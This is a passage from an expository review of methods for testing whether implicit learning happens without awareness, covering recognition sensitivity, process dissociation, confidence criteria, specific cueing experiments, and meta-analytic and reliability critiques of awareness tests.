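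*Sensitivity* means giving people the best conditions for retrieving what they know, including the cues they had during the task. The scanner study's questions were purely verbal. Seeing the ring flash again might bring back a feeling about where the line should be, even if talking about rings and lines would not.

### Choosing, generating and recognising

In a generation task, participants see the original display without the target and say where the target should be. This meets the sensitivity criterion better than an interview and gives many answers per person. But a correct answer may come from the same implicit learning that speeds up responses. If participants' attention moves automatically to the right of the ring, they may point there without knowing why.

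*Implicit Learning of Parity and Magnitude Associations with Number Color* reports that participants matched numbers with colours better than chance after exposure to numbers whose colours were related to whether the number was odd or even, or large or small. Of the 36 who completed a questionnaire, only two reported a link between colour and odd or even numbers, and only five a link with size, and none of these descriptions was fully accurate. The researchers argue that people consciously following a rule would have scored close to 100%, whereas nobody who completed the questionnaire reached 90%. That is a fair argument against full and confident knowledge of the rule. But researchers disagree about whether participants in such studies have conscious hunches, and somebody with a hunch would also score between chance and 90%.

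People sometimes claim to know more than they can show when tested. In *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing*, 9 of 16 participants reported on a questionnaire that they had noticed a consistent association between the target and the ratio of moods in the display. But in the generation task, the group was right on 4.46% of trials, below the 7.14% expected from guessing. Used alone, the two measures could have led the researchers to opposite conclusions about whether most participants were aware.

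Recognition tests have participants say whether a display is one they saw during the task. The score has to allow for the fact that some people say yes more readily than others. *Sensitivity* in the statistical sense, written d', does this by comparing how often a person says yes to displays that they saw with how often they say yes to new ones:

*d'* = *z*(proportion of yes answers to old displays) − *z*(proportion of yes answers to new displays)

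Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A cautious person who says yes to 60% of old displays and 50% of new ones has a d' of about 0.25, as does a less cautious person who says yes to 80% of old displays and 72% of new ones. Someone who can't tell old displays from new ones has a d' of 0, however often they say yes.

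A d' above zero shows that people can tell old displays from new ones, but not how they do it. Timmermans and Cleeremans give the example of someone who finds a word familiar but can't say with any confidence whether it was on an earlier list. A researcher has to decide whether that memory is implicit or explicit before treating d' as a measure of awareness.

*Process dissociation*, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby developed, takes a different approach. Instead of looking for a test that only conscious knowledge can affect, researchers set conscious and unconscious influences against each other. In the memory version, people study a list of words and then complete word beginnings. Under *inclusion* instructions they try to use words from the list, and under *exclusion* instructions they try to avoid them. Let C be the probability that a person consciously remembers a word, and U the probability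 that it comes to mind automatically. If the two are independent, the probability of completing a stem with a studied word is

*inclusion* = C + (1 − C) × U

*exclusion* = (1 − C) × U

and C is the difference between them. If people use studied words for 60% of the stems under inclusion and 24% under exclusion, C is 0.36 and U is 0.24 ÷ 0.64, or 0.375. A real analysis would also allow for words that people would have used without studying the list.

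In the ring task, an experimenter could ask people to point to the side where the line usually did *not* appear. Those who know the rule will avoid the likely side, and those who have learned nothing will choose it half the time. If participants choose the likely side more than half the time, something they learned is working against their intentions. Because this would be a positive finding, researchers would not have to prove that awareness is zero. But the test still depends on participants acting on whatever they consciously know, and they may not do so if they only have a hunch. Timmermans and Cleeremans cite a 2014 study by Sandberg and colleagues in which knowledge that participants used despite exclusion instructions turned out to be very weakly conscious when they were asked about it.

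### Confidence and two criteria for unconscious knowledge

In 1885 Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found that they could correctly judge which of two objects was heavier or brighter more often than chance, even when they had no confidence in their answers. Modern researchers who collect confidence ratings look for the same mismatch between accuracy and confidence. They need to know whether participants have knowledge and whether participants know that they have it. Dienes and Berry call the latter *metaknowledge* and describe two ways it can be missing.

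Researchers using the *guessing criterion* look only at answers that participants call guesses. If these are right more often than chance, participants have knowledge that they don't know they have. Researchers using the *zero-correlation criterion* look at all the answers and check whether participants are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If not, participants can't tell their knowledge from their guesses.

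Both criteria depend on people using the scale consistently. In *Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains in Implicit Learning of Form-Meaning Connections*, participants who said they were guessing on two-choice questions were right 61% of the time. But their average confidence in these answers was 5.9 percentage points above 50%, the level for a pure guess, so some of the "guesses" may have been hunches. The researchers checked this with the zero-correlation criterion and found that participants were no more confident in correct guesses than in wrong ones. This is a good way to use the criteria together, because someone with a conscious hunch should feel at least slightly surer when the hunch is right.

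Tavera and Haider (2024), in *The role of selective attention in implicit learning*, combined a generation task with confidence ratings. In their second experiment, 29 participants searched for an F among 15 Rs, which were all one colour that changed from trial to trial. Three of the six colours each perfectly predicted which of four places the F would be in, and the other three did not predict its place. Over 720 trials, participants came to find the F faster when the colour was predictive.

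They then saw similar displays without the F, chose one of the four places, and rated their confidence from 1 (a complete guess) to 4 (absolutely certain). For the predictive colours they chose correctly 30% of the time, slightly but significantly above the 25% expected from guessing. By a strict objective standard, this would make them aware of the rule. But they were right on about 20% of the answers they rated 3 or 4 and about 29% of those they rated 1 or 2, so they were, if anything, less accurate when more confident. Tavera and Haider conclude that the knowledge was implicit.

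The above-chance score did not come from a few people who were confident that they knew the rule. Guesses are right a quarter of the time, so to score 30%, participants would need to know the answer on about 7% of trials, or 47 of the 696 answers about predictive colours. They gave high confidence ratings to only 66 answers in total. If those had included the 47 known answers, well over half of the 66 would have been correct, but far fewer were.

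It may have come from hunches, though. A participant with a vague feeling about green would probably rate their answer 2, and Tavera and Haider counted both 1 and 2 as low confidence. There were 216 such answers. Comparing the 1s with the 2s would be a better test of faint conscious knowledge than comparing both with the 66 high ratings, which amount to just over two per person.

Participants might also have scored above chance without using colour. The F had appeared less often in one of the four places than in the others, and no colour predicted that place. A participant who had learned only to avoid it would be right a third of the time on the predictive colours. Tavera and Haider acknowledge that chance could be set at 33% for this reason, but describe 25% as the more conservative choice, which it is in the sense that it makes awareness easier to find. If participants used only the frequencies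 of the places, though, their answers reflected no knowledge of the colour rule, so their confidence could not show whether such knowledge was conscious. In the first experiment, which used shapes instead of colours, participants chose correctly 27% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. If their correct answers were luck, they had no basis for being more confident in those than in their wrong ones.

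In wagering tasks, people bet money on their answers instead of rating their confidence, on the theory that they will reveal a hunch if they can profit from it. Timmermans and Cleeremans point out that this works only if people have nothing to lose. If a wrong answer costs money, those who dislike risk may bet low despite what they know. A high bet is also ambiguous, because it may express a gut feeling that the person can't explain.

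### Does a correct guess count as awareness?

Suppose 18 people finish the ring task and say they noticed nothing. When they are then made to choose a side, 16 choose correctly, and all 16 insist they were guessing. Those who favour objective measures would say the group was aware of the rule, since people could use what they had learned to answer a question about it, while those who favour subjective measures would disagree because people did not know they had learned it.

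Supporters of objective measures argue that little can be concluded from a participant saying "guess". Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, call this the criterion problem. Two people can have the same borderline experience, and the more cautious one will deny it, so an experimenter who relies on what people say will mistake caution for unconsciousness. A forced choice avoids this because participants have to give an answer. Similarly, if a student claims to have guessed every answer in an exam but scores 80%, the teacher will assume that the student remembered something and lacked confidence in it. Ordinary weak memory explains the score, so there is no need to assume a separate, unconscious store of knowledge.

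Supporters of subjective measures can reply that this standard rules out, by definition, any unconscious knowledge that can influence a choice. Timmermans and Cleeremans discuss *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they are blind in part of their visual field, yet can detect targets there when made to guess. If correct guessing counts as awareness, these patients see the targets and are wrong to say they don't. Some researchers do think the patients have severely degraded vision, but that is a claim about their experience, which correct guesses alone can't establish.

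Timmermans and Cleeremans argue that it is circular to trust an objective measure, such as a forced choice, over a person's own report when the two conflict. No one can observe another person's awareness directly, and researchers came to treat correct identification as a sign of awareness because it usually goes along with people saying that they are aware. In reply to Newell and Shanks, *Better tests of consciousness are needed* (Ogilvie and Carruthers, 2014) makes the milder point that people's reports are sometimes the best evidence of what they experience.

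Dienes and Berry add an empirical argument for the guessing criterion. If knowledge that people take for guesswork also behaves differently from knowledge they are confident in, the criterion marks a real difference in the mind. According to *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars*, the criterion separates knowledge that people can retrieve while their attention is divided from knowledge that they can't. Such evidence could help resolve the dispute, but it isn't decisive so far, because strong and weak versions of the same conscious knowledge might also differ in how well they survive distraction.

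The objective side has the better argument about caution, and the subjective side has the better argument about definitions. Stockart and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers that includes both Dienes and Shanks, recommend using both kinds of measure where possible. They mainly discuss stimuli that people don't consciously perceive, but they say the same issues apply to implicit processing. They see no definitive way to tell whether people who deny awareness but choose correctly were slightly aware or were guided by something unconscious. The philosopher Ian Phillips replies in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* that the disagreement is about theory, so it would persist even if everyone followed the group's recommendations. *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information* illustrates his point by tracing subjective measures to particular theories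 of consciousness. These include higher-order theories, according to which people are aware of something only if they represent themselves as having it in mind.

Researchers can still match the measure to the claim. To claim that what people learned is separate from all their conscious knowledge, they need to rule out conscious hunches, and a "no" in an interview isn't enough. If they claim only that people are unaware of their own knowledge, they need to find out what people believe they know, so confidence ratings are more relevant than correct choices. This narrower claim is also the one most closely related to introspective access. A person who picks the right-hand side and sincerely calls it a guess has used what they learned without realising they had learned it.

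## Experiments with simpler rules and stricter tests

In the grammar experiments, participants could do well just by knowing letter pairs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a rule so simple that knowing only part of it wouldn't help. If red dots always move left, the only thing to learn about red is that it goes with left, and the experimenter can test for exactly that knowledge by asking "Which way do red dots usually move?"

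The drawback of a simple rule is that people easily notice it, so the experimenter has to get them to take in the predictive feature without wondering what it is for.

### Colours that predict a direction

In *Unconscious associative learning with conscious cues*, Alamia, Orban de Xivry and colleagues (2016) showed participants a patch of moving dots for 300 milliseconds. Participants clicked the left or right mouse button to report which way the dots were moving, and a high or low tone told them whether they were right. For the first seven blocks of 60 trials the dots were white, and the experimenters adjusted how many of them moved together to keep each person's accuracy between 70% and 80%. After that the dots were red, green or blue. Dots of one colour always moved left, dots of another always moved right, and dots of the third were equally likely to move either way. The experimenters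 did not tell participants about this rule. On a tenth of the trials participants also had to report the colour, which made them attend to it and gave them a reason for the colours that was unrelated to the direction of motion.

The colour is not strictly a cue in the sense used so far, because it is part of the target and appears at the same time. It also doesn't indicate where to look. But as in the ring task, the question is what participants know about the rule.

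The first 14 participants were more accurate when the colour was predictive, and none of them reported the association afterwards. The advantage disappeared in blocks 16 and 17, when the experimenters broke the link between colour and direction, and came back in block 18, when they restored it, so the predictive colours were not just easier to see. People may still have relied on colour while the link was broken. If red dots went either way equally often, a lingering tendency to answer "left" to red would help on half of the red trials and hurt on the other half, leaving average accuracy about the same as for the neutral colour.

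In a second experiment, 23 new participants did eight coloured blocks and then immediately took three tests. In a generation test, they saw a motionless coloured patch and chose a direction, or saw moving white dots and chose a colour. In a familiarity test, they rated combinations of colour and direction, including some that had never occurred. The third test was a short questionnaire that ended with a direct question about whether they had noticed any association between colour and motion.

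Five people described the association correctly. One got a single colour right, two proposed wrong associations, and the others had noticed nothing. The 18 who did not describe the full association were still faster and more accurate with predictive colours. But they matched colours with directions no better than chance, and they did not find real combinations more familiar than false ones.

To support the claim that these participants knew nothing, Alamia and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. A *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here they compared the hypothesis that the association made no difference to the answers with the hypothesis that it did. The factors in favour of no difference were 33 for choosing a direction, 90 for choosing a colour and 38 for familiarity. Alamia and colleagues count anything above 3 as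 strong evidence.

These figures are better than a bare null result, but less decisive than they look. The method compares how well two models fit after penalising the more complex one, which in effect assumes that any real effect is fairly large. Results from people with very faint knowledge can therefore count as evidence that they had none. The 18 participants chose a direction for a predictive colour roughly 360 times in total. If those answers were independent, the group would have needed to be right about 56% or 57% of the time for the test to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing their answers from guesses. Answers from one person are not independent, so the test was less sensitive than that. It makes substantial knowledge unlikely, but it could have missed a hunch that raised accuracy to 53%.

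Finally, the experimenters told all 23 people the rule and ran two more blocks. The advantage for predictive colours became much larger in both accuracy and speed. Alamia and colleagues argue that anyone who had known the rule earlier would have shown this larger advantage earlier. The argument is stronger here than in the ring task, because someone who knows the colour rule can ignore the motion and answer by colour, whereas the ring never showed which key to press. It is weaker at ruling out hunches, since a person with a vague feeling about red might not trust it enough to stop watching the dots.

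The same laboratory found the effect again in *Strong Conscious Cues Suppress Preferential Gaze Allocation to Unconscious Cues*, using two patches on the screen and an eye tracker. The 20 participants who had not noticed the association tended to look at the patch with the predictive colour, mostly when the motion in both patches was weak. Their awareness was tested only with a questionnaire, so the evidence that they were unaware is weaker than in the 2016 study. The study does still show people attending to a source of information whose value they did not report.

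### A learned rule or the last red trial

Alamia and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out how the learning worked. In one, 14 people did the coloured blocks without the tones, and predictive colours gave them no significant advantage. The researchers concluded that the learning depends on reinforcement, in which feedback strengthens whatever led to a correct response.

The other experiment tested whether people link the colour to the motion or to the button press. Twenty-four participants saw dots move up or down, and the buttons for "up" and "down" swapped in every block. In one group, each predictive colour stayed paired with the same direction throughout, and in the other, with the same button. The researchers expected the second group to do better but found no difference, and concluded that people can learn either link.

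The design does not quite support this conclusion. Within each block, a predictive colour went with one direction and one button, so participants in any group who started afresh in each block could have learned both links. *Disentangling semantic and response learning effects in color-word contingency learning* (Geukes, Vorberg and Zwitserlood, 2019) used a cleaner design, in which invented words could predict a colour, a button or both independently. It also varied whether participants knew about the associations, and found no influence of this knowledge.

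The possibility of starting afresh again raises the doubt that participants in the ring task might only be carrying something over from a recent trial. Rothermund, Kapinos and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term Contingency Learning Depends on Contingency Awareness*, studied a task in which people press a key to name the colour of a printed word, and each word appears more often in one colour than in the other. People respond faster to the usual combination. Much of this benefit arises because seeing the word brings back the response they made to it last time, which was usually the same one. Within blocks, the benefit fell from 8 milliseconds to 2 once the researchers accounted for the last response to the same word.

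To remove such memories, Rothermund and colleagues alternated between two sets of words, so that each word returned only after more than 30 other trials. On those first reappearances, the 110 participants responded 10 milliseconds faster to a word in its usual colour if they could later pick out that colour, and 1 millisecond faster if they could not. The researchers warn that they may have missed a small effect that occurs without awareness, particularly because their rule was weak.

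The same explanation fits the coloured-dot results well. Each colour came back after one to five trials, or roughly 1.4 to 7 seconds, and Rothermund and colleagues cite evidence that memories of single responses fade over about two to ten seconds. While the association held, the correct answer on the last red trial was always correct on the next one. During the suspension it would have been wrong as often as right, and it would have become useful again almost as soon as the association returned. The responses in blocks 16 and 17 could help to decide between the two accounts. If people had learned the association, they would keep answering "left" to red, whereas if they were relying on memory of the last red trial, their answers would vary with that trial. Alamia and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these blocks, which doesn't distinguish the two.

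Memory of the last trial is less likely to explain the results of Livesey, Harris and Harris (2009), in *Attentional Changes During Implicit Learning*. Their participants watched a rapid stream of letters, two of them red, then pressed a left or right key depending on which circle lit up, and finally typed the two red letters. Whenever one particular letter appeared in red, the same circle always followed. That letter came up on one trial in five, so usually well over ten seconds had passed since it last appeared. In the first experiment, 32 people responded 15.5 milliseconds faster after it than after an equally common red letter that predicted nothing. One had noticed the relationship, and four more could name the letter and its side once they learned from the questionnaire that such a letter existed. The other 27 still showed the effect.

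In the second experiment, none of the 26 participants volunteered the relationship. When asked which side the letter predicted, 11 answered correctly, compared with the 13 expected from guessing. The effect was as large in those who answered wrongly as in those who answered correctly. One question per person is a weak test of whether the group knew the relationship, but the answers gave no hint that it did. The predictive letter also became easier to see. People often miss the second of two targets when it follows the first very closely, but participants missed the predictive letter less often than its equally common counterpart.

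### A rule that players could act on

All of these effects are small changes in speed or accuracy. In *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition*, Tran and Pashler (2017) tested whether people would also act on a rule they could not state. In their video game, a cartoon "demon" rises from the bottom of the screen and waits until the player clicks on it. It then passes behind a V-shaped barrier, and three seconds later it comes out fast on the left or right. The player scores by clicking on it again before it leaves the screen. Someone who knows which side to expect can move the cursor there and wait.

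The demons differed in colour, eye size and horn height. In three of the four groups, long horns always meant left and short horns always meant right. Ninety-seven people completed up to six blocks of 30 plays, and could stop early if they got a perfect score in a block.

| Group | Players | Horns predict the side? | Instructions about horns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 21 | No | None | 2 had a perfect block |
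| Uninstructed | 26 | Yes | None | 14 had a perfect block |
| Dimension | About 50 in these two groups | Yes | Horn height predicts something | Near-perfect by the end |
| Full instruction | (as above) | Yes | The exact rule | Near-perfect by the end |

Afterwards, players listed up to three hunches about how to predict the demon. In the uninstructed group, 13 people described the rule, and all of them had had a perfect block. Another 11 could not describe it. Only one of those 11 had a perfect block, about the same rate as in the control group, and the 11 scored no better overall than the controls. Two gave answers too muddled to classify.

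Eleven people are too few to show that unaware players gain nothing, so Tran and Pashler repeated the experiment with 200 students, half of them controls. Eye size was now the predictor, and the demon was visible for only half a second after it came out. Forty of the 100 students who could have used the rule mentioned the eyes. The other 60 scored like the controls (p = 0.79). Tran and Pashler also recorded where the cursor was just before the demon emerged, and these 60 had it on the correct side no more often than on the wrong side.

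Asking for hunches could have missed faint knowledge, but this hardly matters, because the people classed as unaware showed no benefit that such knowledge might explain. People can also be too ready to offer a rule. In the first experiment, 17 of the 21 controls proposed one even though their demons moved at random, and their average confidence was 59%.

Tran and Pashler's results suggest that players needed awareness to use the rule, but do not prove it. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn repeated lists, sets two conditions for calling awareness necessary. People who report no awareness must show no learning, and in everyone else awareness must come before the improvement. The first condition seems to hold here. For the second, Tran and Pashler looked at the plays just before the last miss that preceded each successful player's five straight hits. Players scored on only 44%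 of these plays in the first experiment and 40% in the second, so the researchers concluded that they had improved suddenly from complete ignorance. But someone who scores half the time will get five hits in a row by luck after 62 plays on average, so some players' five hits may have been a lucky streak. Players also reported their hunches only at the end, so nobody knows when they became aware.

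Even a real jump in performance would not show that conscious discovery caused it. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people a task much like the coloured dots, and trained 99 very small neural networks on a simplified version. The networks learned by small adjustments, yet 46 of them improved abruptly. Those 46 had already built up a stronger connection for colour, but it had no effect until another part of the network let the colour signal through. Tran and Pashler also allow that players might build up knowledge unconsciously and become aware of it only once it predicts well. In that case, the players who remained unaware at the end would mostly be those who had learned least.

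Human participants in the study by Löwe and colleagues also showed how easily people can notice this kind of rule. Fifty-seven of the 99 said they had used colour, whereas five of 23 described the association in Alamia's second experiment. In Löwe's task, the dots stayed visible for up to two seconds, and there were only two colours, both of which became predictive partway through. Near the end, on trials with the weakest motion, people who reported using colour were right 91.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the others.

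Ten of the 42 people who did not report using colour had improved as abruptly as those who did, which could explain the second figure. People who never improved suddenly had scored about 62% on weak-motion trials before colour became useful. If the ten reached 91% and the other 32 stayed at 62%, the average would be 69%, which looks like a little learning without awareness. The ten may have used colour without realising it, or may just have answered the questionnaire badly.

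### Guessing correctly without getting faster

In *The relation between implicit statistical learning and proactivity as revealed by EEG*, 48 people watched a series of shapes or colours and pressed a button whenever a particular target appeared. Three other stimuli served as cues. The target followed one seven times out of eight, another twice out of eight, and the third never. Twenty-two people noticed what the first cue predicted. The 26 who did not were no faster when the target followed that cue than when it followed the second, and their brain responses to the cues did not differ either.

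Their brain response to the target did change. The researchers analysed the P300, a brain wave that follows a stimulus a person is watching for, and estimated which parts of the brain produced it. When targets were predictable, the unaware group showed an additional contribution from the cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain, compared with a separate task in which targets came at random. The researchers interpret this as implicit learning that was not enough to help people prepare. This evidence is fairly indirect because it relies on locating brain sources from scalp electrodes. The wave recorded at the scalp did not distinguish the two groups.

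After these 26 people had said that the order was random, the experimenters made them guess which stimulus usually came before the target. Thirteen (50%) chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected by chance. If everyone had been guessing, 13 or more would have been correct in only about one in 200 such experiments. A group in which nine people knew the answer and 17 guessed would, on average, produce about the same score.

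Unlike the coloured-dot participants, who performed better but showed no knowledge of the rule on the tests, these participants showed some knowledge but did not perform better. Their answers suggest that people can have weak knowledge of a rule without responding any faster, so a slightly above-chance forced-choice score does not by itself explain a reaction-time effect.

### Why the results conflict

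| Experiment | Unaware people | Delay between predictor and outcome | Better performance? | Forced answers about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alamia and colleagues, second experiment | 18 | None | Yes | At chance |
| Livesey and colleagues, second experiment | 26 | 0.4–0.6 seconds | Yes | 11 of 26 right (chance 13) |
| Tran and Pashler, second experiment | 60 | At least 2 seconds | No | None collected |
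| EEG study | 26 | 0.8–1.4 seconds | No | 13 of 26 right (chance 6.5) |

Feedback on every trial can't be the whole explanation. Alamia and colleagues found no learning without it, but the demon game also gives immediate feedback, since players see where the demon comes out and whether they have scored. The tasks differ in the delay between the predictive feature and the outcome. Unaware people benefited when the two came together or within about half a second of each other, and the ring task fits this pattern. They did not benefit when the gap was longer. The EEG researchers point to a similar pattern in studies of conditioning, where people seem to need awareness if a gap separates the two stimuli. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, and none of these experiments varied only the delay.

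Tran and Pashler favour the idea that unconscious learning can adjust perception or movement but can't supply a strategy. A slight leaning towards "left" is enough to tip an uncertain judgement about dots, whereas a demon hunter has to decide to move the cursor before there is anything to click on. *One Link to Link Them All* offers some support. People learned to associate one stimulus with a second, and the second with a response, and whether the first stimulus then activated the response depended strongly on awareness. The EEG result fits less well, because a faster button press seems unlikely to require a strategy. *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* also fits less well, because the way distracting colours draw attention when they signal a reward seems about as automatic as any effect.

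The unaware demon hunters may have failed to learn because they paid no attention to the horns. The horns were conspicuous, differing in height by a ratio of five to one, but players never had to report them and could have ignored them. Alamia's participants had to report the colour from time to time, and Livesey's had to report the red letters. Livesey and colleagues found no learning when the predictive letter was a white one that participants did not have to report. However, making a feature stand out may mainly help conscious learners. In *Being in the Know*, only fully aware participants learned more about salient cues.

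The type of response also differs. Most of the positive results come from two-choice key presses under time pressure, which people may come to make partly by habit. *Underlying Sources of Response-Response Contingency Learning* reports robust learning of which key press follows which, even without awareness and after allowing for memory of the last matching sequence. In the game, people instead had to move a cursor into position and wait for the target. Because the game changed the response, the delay and the need for a strategy together, its results can't show which of them mattered.

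Low statistical power could plausibly explain part of the conflict. Alamia and colleagues compared predictive and neutral colours within the same person over hundreds of trials, so differences in skill between people cancelled out. Tran and Pashler compared unaware players with a separate control group. Their second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of slightly under half a standard deviation, while their first needed a difference of about one standard deviation for the same chance. Counting only hits and misses is also a coarse measure, because a player who reacts ten milliseconds sooner will usually catch the same demons. The cursor positions are better evidence, because they would show whether players tended towards the correct side even when they missed. They make a large unconscious benefit unlikely, but not one the size of the ring effect.

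A modified version of the game could separate several of these explanations. If the experimenters added a third horn length that predicted nothing, they could compare each player's click times with and without a useful cue, which would reveal small gains in speed. They could also ask about the horns on a tenth of the plays to ensure that players looked at them, and shorten the demon's time behind the barrier for half of the players. If unaware players then benefited only when the delay was short, the need for a strategy could not explain their earlier failure.

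## Pooled data and reanalyses of awareness tests

An awareness test on 20 or 30 people can easily miss a faint hunch, but pooling the results of a hundred such tests may reveal one. Pooling requires many experiments with nearly the same task. Experiments with a single cue-target rule are too few and too varied, so most of this work has been on *contextual cueing*, an effect that Chun and Jiang described in 1998.

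In the usual task, participants search for a T lying on its side among Ls and press one of two keys to report which way it points. Half of the displays are new. The other half come from a small set, often 12, that is repeated throughout the session, and each of these displays has the T in the same place every time it appears. The experimenters don't mention the repetition. Participants get faster at all the displays, but they improve more on the repeated ones, so they have learned something about where the T is in those arrangements.

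Most experimenters then give a recognition test that mixes old and new displays. Others replace the T with another L and ask participants to guess where the T should be. If the scores don't differ significantly from chance, the researchers usually call the learning implicit.

People reliably search faster when the spatial arrangement repeats, but the evidence is weaker for repeated objects. *Top-Down Attentional Guidance Based on Implicit Learning of Visual Covariation* (Chun and Jiang, 1999) reported that people also search faster when the same objects keep appearing together in changing positions. *Revisiting object contextual cueing* (Gaál, Kojouharova and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with 25 people and found no significant advantage for repeated combinations. The researchers then told one group of 20 to search actively and another to let the target pop out, and neither group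 showed the effect. Some people were faster with repeated combinations and others slower, which the researchers suggest may reflect cognitive style, though noise alone could produce the same spread. The samples were small enough that the experiments could have missed a modest effect, but the results do cast doubt on whether people learn object combinations at all, whereas the dispute over the spatial version is about what people know.

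### One test in five

*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) collected 181 analyses of awareness tests from 73 studies of spatial contextual cueing. Of these analyses, 21.5% were significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance if participants had known nothing. In two-thirds of the tests, the group scored at least slightly above chance.

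Ninety-six of the analyses contained enough detail to calculate an effect size, which here is the group's average distance above chance divided by the standard deviation between people. (This is a different measure from d'.) The average effect was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 62% of people score above chance, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

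The median test had 16 participants. If the true effect size is 0.31, a test with that many people has about a 21% chance of producing a significant result, and Vadillo and colleagues found almost exactly that proportion of tests to be significant. An experimenter would need 84 people for an 80% chance. The published results are therefore close to what we would expect if participants usually had a little awareness and experimenters usually tested too few people to detect it.

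Journals' preference for significant results seems unlikely to have created the pattern, because researchers who want to show implicit learning hope for a non-significant awareness test. Chance findings should also be most common in poor tests, but significant results were more common in tests with more trials, and possibly in those with more participants. Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that their average of 0.31 may be too high, because the original researchers often reported only that an awareness test was non-significant, and such tests could not be included in the average.

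The average effect was still 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) after Vadillo and colleagues removed every individually significant test. They take this as evidence that the literature isn't a mixture of truly conscious and truly unconscious learning. The argument is not very strong, because small samples would leave many aware groups among the non-significant results. If participants in half of the experiments knew nothing, and the effect in the other half was 0.6, about four in ten of the aware groups would still miss significance with 16 people per test. Those groups would keep the average of the remaining tests above zero.

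The same researchers also calculated Bayes factors for the 96 tests, and these are more favourable to defenders of implicit learning. Most favoured the absence of awareness, though none did so strongly, and some of the others strongly favoured its presence. So the data fit a small amount of awareness in most experiments, but they do not show that it was present in every one.

A small effect can arise when each person recognises a few displays and guesses about the rest, rather than knowing a little about every display. Vadillo and colleagues simulated people who recognise two of the 12 repeated displays with certainty and guess about everything else. Such people say yes to (2 + 10 × 0.5) ÷ 12, or 58%, of the old displays and to 50% of the new ones. With one question per display, this gives an effect of only 0.44, and a little extra noise would reduce it to the level in the published tests.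 *The effect of task-irrelevant objects in spatial contextual cueing* combines the recognition data of 50 people from several small experiments, who said yes to 48.3% of old displays and 40.2% of new ones. They would have produced these figures if they had recognised about one old display in seven and said yes to the rest as often as they did to new displays.

### Removing the people who pass

Many researchers exclude anyone who passes the awareness test. If the remaining participants still respond faster, they supposedly learned without awareness. In *Seeing the Target Matters*, for example, 20 people searched faster when colour and shape followed a learned mapping. The researchers concluded that this advantage was implicit because it remained after they excluded those who had noticed the mapping.

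Vadillo and colleagues use a simple model to show what is wrong with this inference. Each simulated person has a single memory strength, *s*, which varies around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. It contributes to both measures:

*search benefit in milliseconds* = 100*s* + 30*e*₁

*awareness score* = 0.3*s* + *e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent noise terms with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average search benefit is 100 milliseconds. Among people whose awareness score is zero or below, it is still about 70 milliseconds, although the model contains no unconscious knowledge. Most of these people do have some memory of the displays, but noise pushed their awareness scores down. Because of *regression to the mean*, people selected for a low score on a noisy test will on average be closer to normal on any related measure.

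*Spatial enhancement due to statistical learning tracks the estimated spatial probability* shows how the mistake can arise. One location on the screen contained the target more often than the others, and ten participants failed to identify it afterwards. They still responded 70 milliseconds faster to targets there, so the researchers concluded that awareness was unnecessary. But the aware participants had an advantage of 159 milliseconds, and the single-memory model predicts a smaller benefit in people who fail the test. The location was also favoured more strongly in some groups than in others, and the proportion who failed was highest where it was favoured least, so the "unaware" people may have had less to learn.

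Comparing aware and unaware participants is more informative than testing the unaware group alone. In *Statistical learning of anomalous regions in complex faux X-ray images*, 30 of 96 people noticed that targets appeared more often in one region and could say which. Learning did not differ significantly between them and the other 66. If the same knowledge drives both the answers on the awareness test and the reaction times, people who show more awareness should generally show more learning. The result therefore counts slightly against that view, though how much depends on how accurately the tests sort people.

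### How noise shrinks a correlation

Researchers can also skip the sorting and correlate each person's awareness score with their search benefit. If the correlation is close to zero, they often conclude that conscious knowledge played no part in the search. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, object that neither score measures individuals well enough to support this conclusion.

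The *reliability* of a score is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences between them and not from noise. Researchers can estimate it by splitting each person's trials into two halves, checking how well the halves agree, and correcting for the shorter length. Noise in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

*observed correlation* = *true correlation* × √(*reliability of one measure* × *reliability of the other*)

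If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation will on average be 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.24. A study would need more than 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size as significant. A study with 16 people would usually find no significant correlation.

Across four experiments, each with more than 100 people, the search benefit had an average reliability of about 0.45. The reliability of the awareness tests ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, but these tests were longer than usual. A recognition test with the typical 24 questions has an estimated reliability of about 0.16. With such a test, even a perfect relationship between the search benefit and awareness would appear as a correlation of √(0.45 × 0.16), or about 0.27.

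An effect can be dependable in groups but unreliable in individuals because averaging over many people removes most of the noise from the group's result, while each person's score remains noisy. An effect that is nearly the same size in everyone will be easy to find in a group, but there will be very few real differences between people for a correlation to detect.

### The reply from large samples

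Colagiuri and Livesey (2016) accept much of this criticism but argue that if one memory produces both the search benefit and the recognition score, the two should correlate in large samples, even if noise hides the correlation in small ones. They ran three experiments with 63, 84 and 766 people. Recognition was above chance in all three, so some participants clearly had some awareness. Yet the people who scored above chance did not show a larger search benefit than the others, and in the largest experiment the correlation was 0.03.

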